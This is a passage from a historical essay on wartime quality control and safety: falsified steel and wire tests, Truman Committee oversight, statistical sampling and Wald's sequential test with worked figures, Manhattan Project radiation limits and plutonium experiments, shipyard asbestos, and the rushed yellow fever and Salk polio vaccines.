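The Carnegie-Illinois case began with similar testimony but ended differently. In March 1943 the committee released statements in which employees of the company, a U.S. Steel subsidiary, said they had recorded false strengths and chemical analyses for plate going to the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Allies. *U.S. STEEL TESTS* (1943), in the Grey River Argus, reported the company president J. Lester Perry's explanation that a few people who honestly believed the plates were good had grown "lax under the pressure of heavy production". In May a grand jury charged the company with destroying test records on the night of 17 March, according to the wire report *STEEL COMPANY CHARGED*.

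A year later a jury acquitted Carnegie-Illinois Steel of falsely certifying its tests, and the judge directed an acquittal on the charge about the records. The company announced that it had been completely exonerated and that no witness had testified to a defective plate. In the same statement, it still allowed for "irregularities" in the test reports but called them unimportant. Popular accounts that simply say the firm sold faulty steel leave out the verdict. But even if every plate was sound, a customer has no way to confirm that when employees write down numbers they did not measure.

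A federal grand jury charged officials at Anaconda Wire and Cable's plant in Marion, Indiana, with faking government tests and moving inspection labels from tested wire to untested wire, TIME reported in January 1943. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *FRAUD CHARGES* (1942) describes an alleged device, hidden in the insulation-testing equipment, that let staff pass bad wire while government inspectors watched. The Army restricted Anaconda's wire to use in maneuvers. Defense Media Network puts the defective wire and cable at $6 million and says that half of what went to the Soviet Union was bad.

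In the Indiana case, the company received the maximum fine, $10,000 plus costs. Five officials paid smaller fines, and three of them received suspended jail sentences, according to TIME (1944). The company's fine was so small relative to its sales that it could hardly have deterred anyone, though the publicity may have.

### How the Truman Committee got its information

The committee could compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents, but it could not stop a production line or prosecute anyone. At Lockland, the Army cut the rating and ordered the re-inspection, but only after the senators had obtained sworn testimony that it could not easily dismiss.

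The committee's staff was small, and at first most of it was borrowed. In *Oral History Interview with Wilbur D. Sparks* (Hess, 1969), Sparks, a committee lawyer, recalled spending his first months on the payroll of the Securities and Exchange Commission. He doubted that the committee's annual budget ever exceeded $100,000. Hugh Fulton, the chief counsel, did nearly all the hiring and signed the letters. A typical letter described an allegation to an agency and asked for its side, without committing the senators to anything.

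The committee learned where to look from tips. According to the Levin Center, a staff member later said that the Wright inquiry began with a citizen's letter about false inspection records, and the complaints from Army inspectors gave the senators witnesses who knew the plant. Agencies also occasionally volunteered information. The War Production Board's liaison officer sat in on its chairman's staff meetings and sometimes warned the committee of trouble before it asked, which Sparks said happened at no other department.

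Closed hearings probably mattered as much as public ones. Over seven years, the committee held 432 public hearings and about 300 closed sessions, and heard nearly 1,800 witnesses. In the closed sessions, inspectors could describe a plant before their employers read about it in a newspaper. This did not fully protect them, since the committee accused Greulich and other officers of trying to intimidate witnesses.

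The senators then argued over each draft until they agreed, and all 51 reports were unanimous. This made the reports hard to dismiss as party politics, although it may also have softened them. Because it worried about public morale, the committee wrote what it called "the most favorable and the least critical" report on Lockland that it could issue while still doing its duty.

This kind of oversight worked well for discovering that managers were ignoring inspectors, but it was too slow to serve as a quality check. At a plant with a target of 1,800 engines a month, about three months passed between the first complaints and the Army's change of rating. A few dozen investigators also could not visit every factory in the country.

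### Replacing judgment with a rule

When an inspector at Lockland rejected a bearing, it was his opinion against the company's, and his superiors sided with the company. Statistical quality control could avoid such disputes because the Army and the supplier could agree on a rule for accepting parts before anyone saw them.

The oldest tool of statistical quality control is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised in 1924 at Western Electric, the Bell telephone system's manufacturing company. Suppose a plant checks 100 bearings every shift and finds 2 percent defective on average. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 1.4. Shewhart set the limit for action three standard deviations from the average, here 2 + 3 × 1.4 = 6.2. Six defective bearings in a shift would be unlucky but no reason to act. Seven or more would happen by chance only about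 once in 250 shifts, so the foreman should look for a worn tool or a bad batch of metal. The chart lets the plant find a problem while the machine is still running, before bad bearings fill a warehouse.

At the War Department's request, the American Standards Association published guides to the method in 1941 and 1942. The Army's Ordnance Department, which bought weapons and ammunition, also introduced standard sampling tables with help from Bell engineers. An inspector looked up the batch size and the defect rate the Army would tolerate, and the table gave the number of items to test and the number of failures to allow. Sampling became stricter if a supplier's recent batches had been poor. A good record earned lighter sampling, as it had at Lockland, but under the tables a run of bad results ended it automatically, so the change did not depend on someone writing to a senator.

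Stanford University ran the first intensive course in these methods in July 1942, after the statistician W. Edwards Deming suggested it. The War Production Board then sponsored courses around the country, typically eight days long, and by 1945 they had trained several thousand people from hundreds of firms. Firms reported less scrap, less rework and fewer hours spent on inspection. These reports mostly came from people who had taken the courses and liked them, so they show that the methods were useful in many plants but not how much they improved quality overall.

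### A sampling plan worked through

In acceptance sampling, inspectors test a random sample to decide whether to accept a whole batch, or lot. For example, a plan might test 100 items and accept the lot if at most two are defective. If the lot is large and a fraction *p* of it is defective, the chance of finding exactly *k* defective items is C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 100. The chance of accepting the lot is the sum of these probabilities for *k* = 0, 1 and 2.

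For a lot that is 1 percent defective, the three terms are 36.6, 37.0 and 18.5 percent, which add up to about 92 percent. For a lot that is 5 percent defective, they are 0.6, 3.1 and 8.1 percent, which add up to about 12 percent.

| Share of the lot that is defective | Chance that the plan accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 42% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

The customer and supplier can see the plan's two kinds of error in advance. The plan rejects a good lot (1 percent defective) about 8 percent of the time and passes a bad one (5 percent defective) about 12 percent of the time. A stricter limit would pass fewer bad lots but reject more good ones, so reducing both risks requires a larger sample.

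The arithmetic also shows why a common rule of thumb, testing a tenth of every lot and accepting the lot only if the sample has no defects, works badly. Protection depends mainly on how many items the inspector tests, not on their share of the lot. If 5 percent of the items are defective, a lot of 100 passes more than half the time because the inspector tests only ten items, while a lot of 1,000 passes less than 1 percent of the time because the inspector tests 100.

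### Wald's sequential test

Testing 100 items is wasteful if the first 20 include five bad ones, especially when the test destroys the product, as firing a shell does. Garret Schuyler, a Navy officer, complained that an experienced observer at an ordnance trial could often tell the result long before the last round. In 1943 the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman brought the problem to Abraham Wald, a mathematician in their wartime research group at Columbia University.

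Wald's solution was to update the evidence after every item. The inspector keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad, divided by their probability if it is good. If a bad lot is 5 percent defective and a good one is 1 percent defective, each defective item multiplies the ratio by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each sound item multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99).

Testing stops when the ratio reaches either of two boundaries. The inspector rejects the lot when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the accepted risk of rejecting a good lot and β is the accepted risk of passing a bad one. With the fixed plan's risks of 8 and 12 percent, the boundaries are 0.88/0.08 = 11 and 0.12/0.92 ≈ 0.13.

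Nobody on a factory floor had to multiply anything, because a statistician could turn the boundaries into a table of counts beforehand:

| Defects found so far | Accept on reaching item | Reject if the latest defect came by item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – |
| 1 | 90 | – |
| 2 | 130 | 21 |
| 3 | 170 | 61 |
| 4 | 210 | 101 |

The inspector accepts the lot after 50 sound items in a row and rejects it after two defects among the first 21. On average, this test needs about 74 items for a good lot and 58 for a bad one, compared with 100 under the fixed plan. Wald wrote in 1945 that the saving was often about half, so the saving in this example is relatively small. If a lot is of middling quality, the ratio can stay between the boundaries for a long time, so inspectors usually set a maximum sample size in advance. The government restricted the method's circulation until 1945, but by the end of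 the war the Army's Quartermaster Corps had set up several thousand sequential plans.

### What sampling cannot catch

These percentages hold only if inspectors draw samples at random and record what they find. If the alleged device in Anaconda's test equipment worked as described, a larger sample would have produced more false passes. Inspectors also need a reliable record of what has already failed. A supplier who could submit the same 5-percent-defective lot five times unnoticed would raise the lot's chance of acceptance from 12 percent to 47 percent. This is one reason it mattered that Lockland's inspectors had no rejection stamps.

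Sampling usually misses rare faults even when everyone is honest. If one engine in a thousand has a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 100 will miss it nine times out of ten. If a fault could kill a crew, the plant needs to test every engine or change the process so that the fault can't occur.

Inspectors also have to know which defect to look for. They could not have caught the brittle ship plate by sampling, because none of the required tests measured brittleness.

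## How were workers protected from radiation and dust in wartime?

The doctors of the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs, had to decide what to test for with very little information about plutonium. Chemists first identified the metal in 1941, and by the end of 1944 a full-scale plant was making it. The project employed between 500,000 and 600,000 people, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), and few of them knew what it was for. Shipyard doctors, by contrast, knew that asbestos dust damaged the lungs and knew how to control it, but had little power to make anyone control it.

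### Whom the doctors answered to

The first safety group grew out of physicists' fear of radiation. Arthur Compton ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was designing the first reactors. He recalled that his staff knew how early radiation researchers had died and wondered about "their own life expectancy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Effects of Radiation* (2014). In 1942 he hired the radiologist Robert Stone to run a Health Division that would protect workers and the public.

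General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project for the Army, thought the Chicago scientists' worries about hazards that were still abstract could delay the bomb's development. In the spring of 1943 he set up a Medical Section with authority over Stone's group. Its chief, Stafford Warren, had worked extensively for the Eastman company and knew the demands of industrial production, and he also became Groves's personal physician. Warren and Stone clashed over military oversight and over whether research should serve wartime needs or longer-term learning.

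Contractors provided most of the daily care. At Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, the medical chief worked for DuPont and reported to the assistant plant manager, according to the official history of the medical program by the Army's Manhattan District (1946). So every doctor on the project ultimately answered to someone responsible for producing the bomb. They still had reasons to be careful. The project could hardly replace its skilled people, and the official history describes the memory of workers poisoned by radium paint after the First World War as "very vivid".

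Secrecy made the doctors' work harder. The Manhattan District let related projects exchange only minimal information, and admitted that it then found it very hard to prevent duplicated research. The Army commissioned the Oak Ridge physicians mainly for security reasons. The name "health physics", which the profession still uses, also arose partly from secrecy.

### Limits borrowed from X-rays, radium and lead

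For radiation from outside the body, the project adopted a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day. The roentgen measures X-rays and gamma rays by the electric charge they produce in air. An American advisory committee had recommended this limit before the war but called it provisional. The Manhattan District therefore designed fixed shielding to let through no more than 0.1 roentgen in 24 hours, or about 0.03 in an eight-hour shift. In 1949 the limit fell to 0.3 roentgen a week, roughly half the old rate, according to the Army training text *Maximum Permissible Dose*.

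Enforcing a daily limit required daily measurements. Many workers carried two pocket chambers, pen-sized instruments that lose electric charge when radiation passes through them. Knocks and damp could also discharge them, so clerks wrote down both readings each day and counted the lower one as the dose. From 1944 workers also wore film badges. But the National Academies found that monitoring groups were often short of staff and that women often received no badge, so a zero in the old files can mean that nobody measured the dose.

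Plutonium inside the body was a harder problem. Its alpha particles cannot get through skin, but they can damage bone for decades once the metal settles there. The only useful human evidence came from the women who had painted watch dials with radium and licked their brushes to a point. Dozens of them died, and an expert committee had concluded from the painters' cases in 1941 that a body could safely hold 0.1 microgram of radium. Its chairman, Robley Evans, described this as a level the members would accept "if our own wife or daughter were the subject".

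The project's doctors then worked out how much plutonium would deliver the same energy. Radium decays about 16 times as fast, and the decay products that stay in the body roughly triple its energy, so plutonium should be about 50 times weaker, weight for weight. That gave a limit of 5 micrograms. The 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, or ACHRE, which President Clinton had appointed, traces what happened to the figure:

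| Date | Plutonium allowed in the body (micrograms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 to spring 1945 | 5 | Energy compared with radium |
| From May 1945 | 1 | Animal studies: plutonium settles in the growing part of bone |
| September 1949 | 0.1 | Animal studies: up to 15 times as toxic as radium |
| From January 1950 | 0.5 | Recalculation after a meeting of five experts |

The last change loosened the limit. Wright Langham, a Los Alamos health scientist, had warned that the 0.1 limit could have a "drastic effect" on the laboratory's productivity and add millions of dollars to the cost of its new buildings. He also had scientific objections, and he accepted that work should stop if protecting people required it. The five experts met in Washington four days after he wrote and left no minutes. Their limit was still in force in 1995, which suggests it was reasonable, but only a small group could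 have checked it at the time.

Other limits rested on even less evidence. The Manhattan District had no conclusive data on uranium, so for uranium dust it used the Public Health Service's figure for lead, 150 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It set no limit for beryllium, a light metal used in the bomb work, and did no research on it because doctors thought they already understood the danger. They knew about the acute lung damage, but the slower, often fatal disease that beryllium also causes became clear only after the war.

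### Eighteen patients

In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, and he swallowed some of its contents. The vial held the laboratory's entire stock of plutonium, 10 milligrams, or 2,000 times the limit for one body. The health director, Louis Hempelmann, pumped out Mastick's stomach and told him to recover the plutonium from what came up. Hempelmann had no way to tell how much was still inside him. (Mastick reported no ill effects when ACHRE's staff interviewed him in 1995.)

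Urine tests could show how much plutonium a worker's body held, but only if someone knew what fraction was excreted each day. By March 1945, estimates based on animal data suggested that some Los Alamos workers had 1 microgram or more in their bodies. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with a known dose of plutonium to measure excretion, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, endorsed the plan.

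Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected 18 patients with plutonium: eleven in Rochester, three in Chicago, three in California and one at Oak Ridge. Langham used the results to derive a formula for how much of the dose appears in urine on day *t*, about 0.23 × *t*^−0.77 percent, which is 0.017 percent on day 30. A worker who absorbed 1 microgram would pass less than two ten-thousandths of a microgram that day, so a small error in the formula could hide a dangerous exposure. Laboratories have used versions of the method ever since.

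Researchers gained this knowledge by injecting patients, largely without their consent. In 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the project in 1947, investigated and found charts for 16 of the 18 patients. Only one chart contained evidence of consent, and that patient had received the injection after the commission began to require consent. In Chicago, an investigator recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help others. ACHRE called that misleading because nobody expected the patients to benefit. Some physicians did not know what they were injecting.

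The researchers tried to limit the harm by using small doses and often choosing patients who seemed likely to die before a cancer could develop. But some of the diagnoses were wrong, and a few patients lived for more than twenty years. ACHRE could not establish that the plutonium had injured anyone, but it still judged the experiments unethical and rejected the defense that national security required them. The researchers might have had to keep the names of secret substances from patients, but they could still have asked for volunteers. People later wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to volunteer for such research.

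Secrecy continued after its military purpose had ended. In December 1946 the project's deputy medical director recommended releasing a report on two of the injections. A commission official refused in February 1947, citing the risk of a "devastating lawsuit". That year the commission's general manager required future experiments to have written evidence of consent and some hope of helping the patient. ACHRE concluded that these rules became a reason to hide the earlier experiments, which had not met them. The full plutonium report was not available to the public until 1971, although safety rules for plutonium workers depended on its data.

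The limits seem to have worked fairly well for plutonium. Los Alamos doctors followed about 25 young men who had been heavily exposed in their wartime work, and over fifty years they died at a lower rate than American men generally. One died of a type of bone cancer that plutonium can cause. The group is too small to support many conclusions, but the results rule out anything like the disaster among the dial painters.

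### Spare tubes at Hanford

DuPont built and ran Hanford under a government indemnity, and its engineers doubted that the physicists' figures were exact. Distance was a crude protection, but it would still work if a calculation was wrong. The site's planners wanted about 225 square miles. They put the reactors and the chemical separation plants at least a mile apart and allowed nothing else within four miles of the separation plants, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hanford, WA*.

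The engineers treated the first big reactor in the same way. It was designed to produce 250 million watts, more than a million times the output of the first experimental reactor in Chicago. A pilot reactor was running at Oak Ridge, but it was cooled by air and Hanford's by water, and there was no time to build another pilot, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*. The physicists wanted about 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel. George Graves, a DuPont engineer, insisted on some 500 more, and the finished reactor had 2,004. Some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious.

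The reactor started in late September 1944, ran for some hours, lost power and later restarted by itself. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms as the products of fission decay. It absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can stop the chain reaction. The xenon then decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, until the reaction can start again. Loading the spare tubes with uranium gave the reactor enough extra neutrons to make up for those the xenon absorbed. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's link with the physicists, said, "That was the thing that saved us," in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*.

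This was partly luck, since Graves had not predicted xenon, but an engineering margin can protect against a fault nobody foresaw. The margin added time to DuPont's construction, and without it the plutonium would have been months late. Xenon threatened the schedule more than the workers, however, so the case is better evidence for cautious engineering than for safety as such.

### Uranium on both sides of a wall

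The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The reaction starts when there is enough uranium in one place that neutrons from splitting atoms hit other atoms instead of escaping. Much less uranium is needed when it is dissolved in water, which slows the neutrons and makes them better at splitting atoms. The Army had not told the plant's staff any of this, and men were moving containers of uranium solution around as if it were an ordinary chemical.

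The physicist Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw a large stack of boxes in one room and recognized a problem. Richard Feynman went to do a fuller review and found it "even worse", because there were more boxes on the other side of the wall and neutrons can pass through walls. The Going Postal blog post *Richard Phillips Feynman* quotes his explanation: "If you have too much stuff together, it goes up you see."

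The Army did not want Feynman to tell the staff why the boxes were dangerous. On Oppenheimer's advice, he answered that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the staff knew. The Army gave way, and the engineers changed how they stored and handled uranium. Feynman was a good storyteller and told this story years later, so he may have embellished the details. But the threat was strong because, although he could not close the plant, Los Alamos could withdraw its assurance that the plant was safe, and an officer who went ahead anyway would have been responsible for whatever happened.

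### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised a much larger danger at a meeting in Berkeley. A bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused. If that released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer thought the danger serious enough to tell Compton in person.

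Hans Bethe, who later led the theory group at Los Alamos, checked Teller's figures and found that some of his assumptions did not hold. The fire can spread through very hot air only if fusion produces energy faster than the air radiates it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate about as high as they thought possible. Even at that rate, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

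*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, was dated August 1946, 13 months after the first bomb test. It concluded that a runaway reaction was not to be expected, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such odds and said that igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible.

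Bethe was right about the physics, but the work had obvious weaknesses as a safety review, because everyone who did it was building the bomb and secrecy kept other physicists from checking it for mistakes. Los Alamos made such a mistake before the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because the laboratory had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

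### Two deaths after the war

On the night of 21 August 1945, a week after Japan's surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at Los Alamos, stacking heavy tungsten carbide blocks around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. The blocks reflected neutrons back into the metal, and he wanted to know how many would bring it close to a chain reaction. He dropped one on top, setting off a burst of fission. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) puts the burst at about 10^16 fissions, which release roughly enough energy to bring a litre of cold water to the boil. The burst did not damage the equipment, but Daghlian died 25 days later.

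The laboratory then tightened its procedures, requiring at least two people and audible radiation counters. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment on the same plutonium, using two hollow half-shells of beryllium, when the screwdriver he was using to keep them apart slipped. A guard saw a blue light and felt a wave of heat, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin threw the shells apart by hand, which probably saved some of the others. He died nine days later. Eight people were in the room, which satisfied the new two-person rule but mainly meant that more people were exposed.

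No deadline explains either death, but Slotin formed his habits during the rush. In November 1943 the directors of the Oak Ridge pilot reactor strictly ordered the night crew, which included Slotin, not to start the chain reaction before they arrived in the morning. The reactor needed less uranium than expected, and the crew kept loading. Slotin knocked on the directors' doors at four in the morning to tell them it was running. Feynman could protect the staff at Oak Ridge because he was an outsider with nothing to gain from their output. At Los Alamos the people who best understood the danger were doing the experiments, and they trusted their own skill. After Slotin's death the laboratory ended hand assembly and moved the operators to a control room a safe distance away.

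### What Hanford left behind

Dissolving Hanford's fuel to extract plutonium produced large amounts of radioactive liquid. DuPont stored it in single-walled steel tanks underground until someone found a better solution. Later operators kept adding tanks, and about 56 million gallons of waste eventually accumulated in 177 tanks. About 67 of the 149 older, single-walled tanks have leaked or probably have. The Energy Department began turning the waste into glass only in 2025.

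People living near the plant also breathed some of what it released. Its stacks emitted radioactive iodine, most of it between 1944 and 1947, which settled on pasture where dairy cows grazed. Four miles of empty land gave little protection because the wind carried the gas. Local people learned the scale of the releases in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of old documents.

### The dust everyone knew about

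American doctors were reporting asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, by 1930. Warships used a lot of asbestos to insulate pipes and boilers because it was light and heat-resistant. The naval treaties of the 1920s limited ships' weight, so every pound saved on insulation could go into guns or armor.

The Navy approved the *Minimum Requirements for Safety and Industrial Health in Contract Shipyards* on 20 January 1943, four days after the *Schenectady* broke in two, and the Maritime Commission approved it on 9 February, according to the government's Monthly Catalog. The booklet listed dangerous jobs and described how to do them safely. It recommended exhaust hoods close to the work for lead. For asbestos, it called for separating dusty jobs from other workers, using ventilation or respirators, and conducting regular medical examinations. Most of this advice would still be good practice today.

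Enforcement was difficult because no federal safety inspectorate had the power to fine a private shipyard or shut down a dusty compartment. The Navy and the Maritime Commission sent consultants to the yards, but they could only inspect and recommend. A yard with unsafe conditions could in principle lose its contract, since federal law had required government contractors to provide safe conditions since 1936. But the agencies that would have had to cancel the contract were waiting for the ships. In Britain, by contrast, an official letter of 1945 threatened shipyards with statutory action over asbestos, according to *The Asbestos Hazard at Shipyards* by the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group. The letter does not show that any shipyard was prosecuted.

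The war's main medical study then gave false reassurance about asbestos. An inspection of a Navy contract yard had found a lot of dust and a few workers with apparent asbestosis. For *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels*, Fleischer, Viles and colleagues (1946) followed up by examining 1,074 pipe coverers at several yards. They found three cases and concluded that the trade was not dangerous. But asbestosis usually takes ten or twenty years to appear, and about 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten. All three cases were among the 54 or so who had worked longer, a rate of more than 5 percent in that group, compared with 0.3 percent among all the workers examined.

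In 1964, Irving Selikoff and his colleagues provided the long-term data that had been missing. They traced 632 insulation workers from the New York area who had been in the union before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, against fewer than seven expected. These men worked mostly on buildings, but they used the same materials as the shipyard pipe coverers. In 1978, William Blot and colleagues reported that people in coastal Georgia who had worked in the wartime shipyards were about 1.6 times as likely to develop lung cancer as those who had not. That increase is much smaller, but it covered welders, painters and everyone else who had breathed the same air as the pipe coverers. More than four million Americans worked in shipyards during the war.

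Shipyards did worse at protecting workers from asbestos, a familiar dust, than Los Alamos did with plutonium, a new metal. Secrecy cannot explain the difference, because asbestos was never secret, but fear probably explains part of it. The people handling plutonium included the scientists who set the rules, and they knew how the dial painters had died. A pipe coverer in 1943 felt no ill effects and would have left the yard long before he fell ill. The first federal exposure limit for asbestos under the new workplace safety law came in May 1971.

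## What went wrong when earlier vaccines were rushed to the public?

A bad vaccine usually does its harm within days or months, while the harm asbestos did to pipe coverers took decades to appear. Officials running a rushed vaccine program therefore have a real chance to notice the harm and stop. They had to use that chance in three American programs: the Army's yellow fever vaccination of 1942, the Salk polio vaccine of 1955 and the swine flu campaign of 1976. The programs differed in what officials skipped, who had warned them and how quickly they learned of the harm.

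### Human serum in the yellow fever vaccine

In June 1940 a committee of the National Research Council asked the Rockefeller Foundation to keep 100,000 doses of yellow fever vaccine in stock for the armed forces. The foundation, a private charity whose New York laboratories had developed the vaccine, supplied it free. By April 1942 it had shipped more than seven million doses, mostly to American and British forces. The vaccine contained a live but weakened virus grown in chick embryos. Human serum, the liquid that separates from clotted blood, kept the virus alive in storage.

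The serum came from about 970 donors in Baltimore, many of them medical students. Some donors carried hepatitis B, a virus nobody had yet identified. In March 1942, large numbers of soldiers in California developed jaundice. *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s* (Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins, 2013) reports 49,233 hepatitis cases in the Army that year, nearly all from the vaccine, with 84 deaths. The average patient spent 49 days in hospital.

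Many more men caught the virus without falling ill. For *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987), researchers tested 597 veterans. Among those who had received the suspect vaccine, 97 percent of the men who had developed jaundice and 76 percent of those who had stayed well had hepatitis B antibodies, compared with 13 percent of men who had received a later vaccine without serum. The researchers estimated that the suspect vaccine had infected about 330,000 people.

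The scientists who made the vaccine knew that earlier versions had caused jaundice. *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944), the official inquiry, lists the episodes. English doctors had reported 89 cases among 3,100 people by 1938 and suspected a virus that had entered the vaccine with human serum. In Brazil, three bad batches in 1939 and 1940 led to more than 1,000 cases and at least 32 deaths. The Brazilian laboratory then changed its virus strain, stopped using serum and vaccinated about 200,000 people without any reported jaundice.

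Thomas and colleagues argue that a thorough search of the literature, which contained reports of jaundice after vaccination from as early as 1885, would have prevented the epidemic. This is probably too confident. The Rockefeller scientists had read most of the recent reports but wrongly suspected the stock of virus used to start each batch, so they chose a strain that had caused no trouble in about 600,000 Colombians. Doctors were also giving thousands of blood transfusions a year, and nobody had reported delayed jaundice after them. In 1941, some recipients of Brazil's serum-free vaccine developed encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and vaccination stopped for months. Investigators later blamed the new strain, but at the time the lack of serum was an equally plausible cause.

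The handling of donors is harder to defend. The Colombian laboratory watched its donors for jaundice for a month or more after taking their blood. In Baltimore, a physician gave blood in January 1942, about a month after leaving the hospital with jaundice. He said the whites of his eyes were still yellow. A month's wait would have strained a program that was almost always short of serum. It would also have missed some contamination, because none of the donors who could be questioned about 18 moderately contaminated batches remembered having jaundice.

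The laboratory tested its vaccine for bacteria and for effects on animals. Neither test could detect hepatitis B, and investigators later failed to reproduce the disease convincingly in any animal they tried.

The delay before symptoms appeared made this much worse. Jaundice developed 60 to 150 days after the injection, and the foundation shipped almost half of its doses after 1 January 1942. It made the three worst batches between 5 and 9 February, about a month before anyone reported an outbreak. Those three batches account for 57 percent of the cases that the Army could trace to a particular batch. This was concurrency again, as with the cargo ships, but a faulty dose couldn't be corrected after injection the way a ship could be repaired.

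The Army acted quickly once it noticed the outbreak. The surgeon general sent a team to California on 20 March and stopped all use of the Rockefeller vaccine on 15 April. Cases still rose until the week of 20 June because the men had already had their injections. The team's leader, Wilbur Sawyer, had agreed on the foundation's behalf to expand production and had helped decide to keep using serum, so he was investigating his own decision. His report was still frank, giving doses and cases for each of the 117 batches that went to the Army. It showed that nine batches, with 15 percent of the doses, had caused 88 percent of the cases.

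The Army also vaccinated far more people than it needed to. Its order of January 1941 covered troops stationed in the American tropics, but after Pearl Harbor it decided to vaccinate everyone, since any unit might be sent anywhere. Yellow fever was a serious threat in some places, and an epidemic in Sudan had killed more than 1,500 people in 1940. But after April 1942 the Army vaccinated only people stationed in yellow fever areas or traveling to or through them. It could have adopted the same rule in January 1942, though this would have delayed some troop movements.

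### A polio vaccine licensed in an afternoon

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity, ran the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine using doses that commercial firms made for it. The Star Press (1954), a newspaper in Muncie, Indiana, reassured parents that three laboratories tested every batch for safety: the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's.

Researchers announced on 12 April 1955 that the polio vaccine trial had succeeded, and the government licensed the vaccine within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a history of polio publicity. Six manufacturers already had vaccine in storage. The government had issued provisional requirements a year earlier so that firms could start manufacturing at risk, before the trial results were known.

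The triple testing ended with the trial. Officials then released the polio vaccine the way they normally released vaccines, after reading the manufacturer's written record of how it had made and tested each batch. According to the Public Health Service's own *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the government had completed its tissue culture tests for live virus on only about half of the batches before releasing them, and its monkey tests on six.

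On 25 April the Public Health Service learned of a paralysed child in Chicago who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California firm. By the next evening it knew of five more suspected polio cases among people given Cutter vaccine, all in California. On 27 April, fifteen days after the vaccine was licensed, it asked Cutter to recall all its polio vaccine. The surgeon general paused the whole vaccination program on 8 May, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), an account from the American Association of Immunologists.

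Five firms' vaccines were in use by then. The Public Health Service counted the polio cases that began between 20 April and 21 May among people who had received them:

| Manufacturer | People vaccinated | Paralytic cases | All polio cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 409,000 | 59 | 69 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 10 | 29 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 7 | 11 |
| Parke Davis | 1,234,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Pitman-Moore | 461,000 | 0 | 2 |

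Children who had received Cutter vaccine in school clinics had 35 cases of polio. Some children catch polio every spring, so a few cases were expected even if the vaccine was safe, but earlier years suggested only about five. In 43 of 55 cases with complete records, paralysis began in the limb that had received the injection. The delay between injection and paralysis also matched the delay in monkeys that researchers had injected with live virus. One batch of Wyeth's vaccine looked suspicious too, and Wyeth withdrew what was left of it.

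The toll rose as vaccinated children infected their families. In *The Cutter Incident*, Nathanson and Langmuir (1963) attributed more than 250 cases of polio to Cutter's vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the usual final figures of about 120,000 contaminated doses, 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead.

### Why the kill curve misled people

To make the vaccine, firms grew poliovirus in monkey kidney tissue, filtered the fluid and kept it in formaldehyde at body temperature for at least six days. Formaldehyde makes the virus unable to infect but still able to provoke antibodies.

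At the start, half a cubic centimetre of fluid contained about a million infectious doses. Measurements showed that this number fell by a factor of about 250 a day. After two and a half days, half a cubic centimetre contained only about one infectious dose, and the usual small samples could not measure anything lower. Salk assumed that the decline continued at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line:

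log₁₀ N = 6 − 2.4t

where N is the number of infectious doses in half a cubic centimetre and t is the time in days. At six days, N is 10^−8.4, or one infectious dose in about 125 million cubic centimetres. Salk wrote that a margin of this kind guaranteed "absolute safety".

The line is straight only if formaldehyde reaches every virus particle equally well. Three government statisticians, Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, showed how little it takes to break the rule. Suppose that specks of tissue shield one particle in every 100 million. The number of infectious doses is then

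N = 10^(6 − 2.4t) + 0.01

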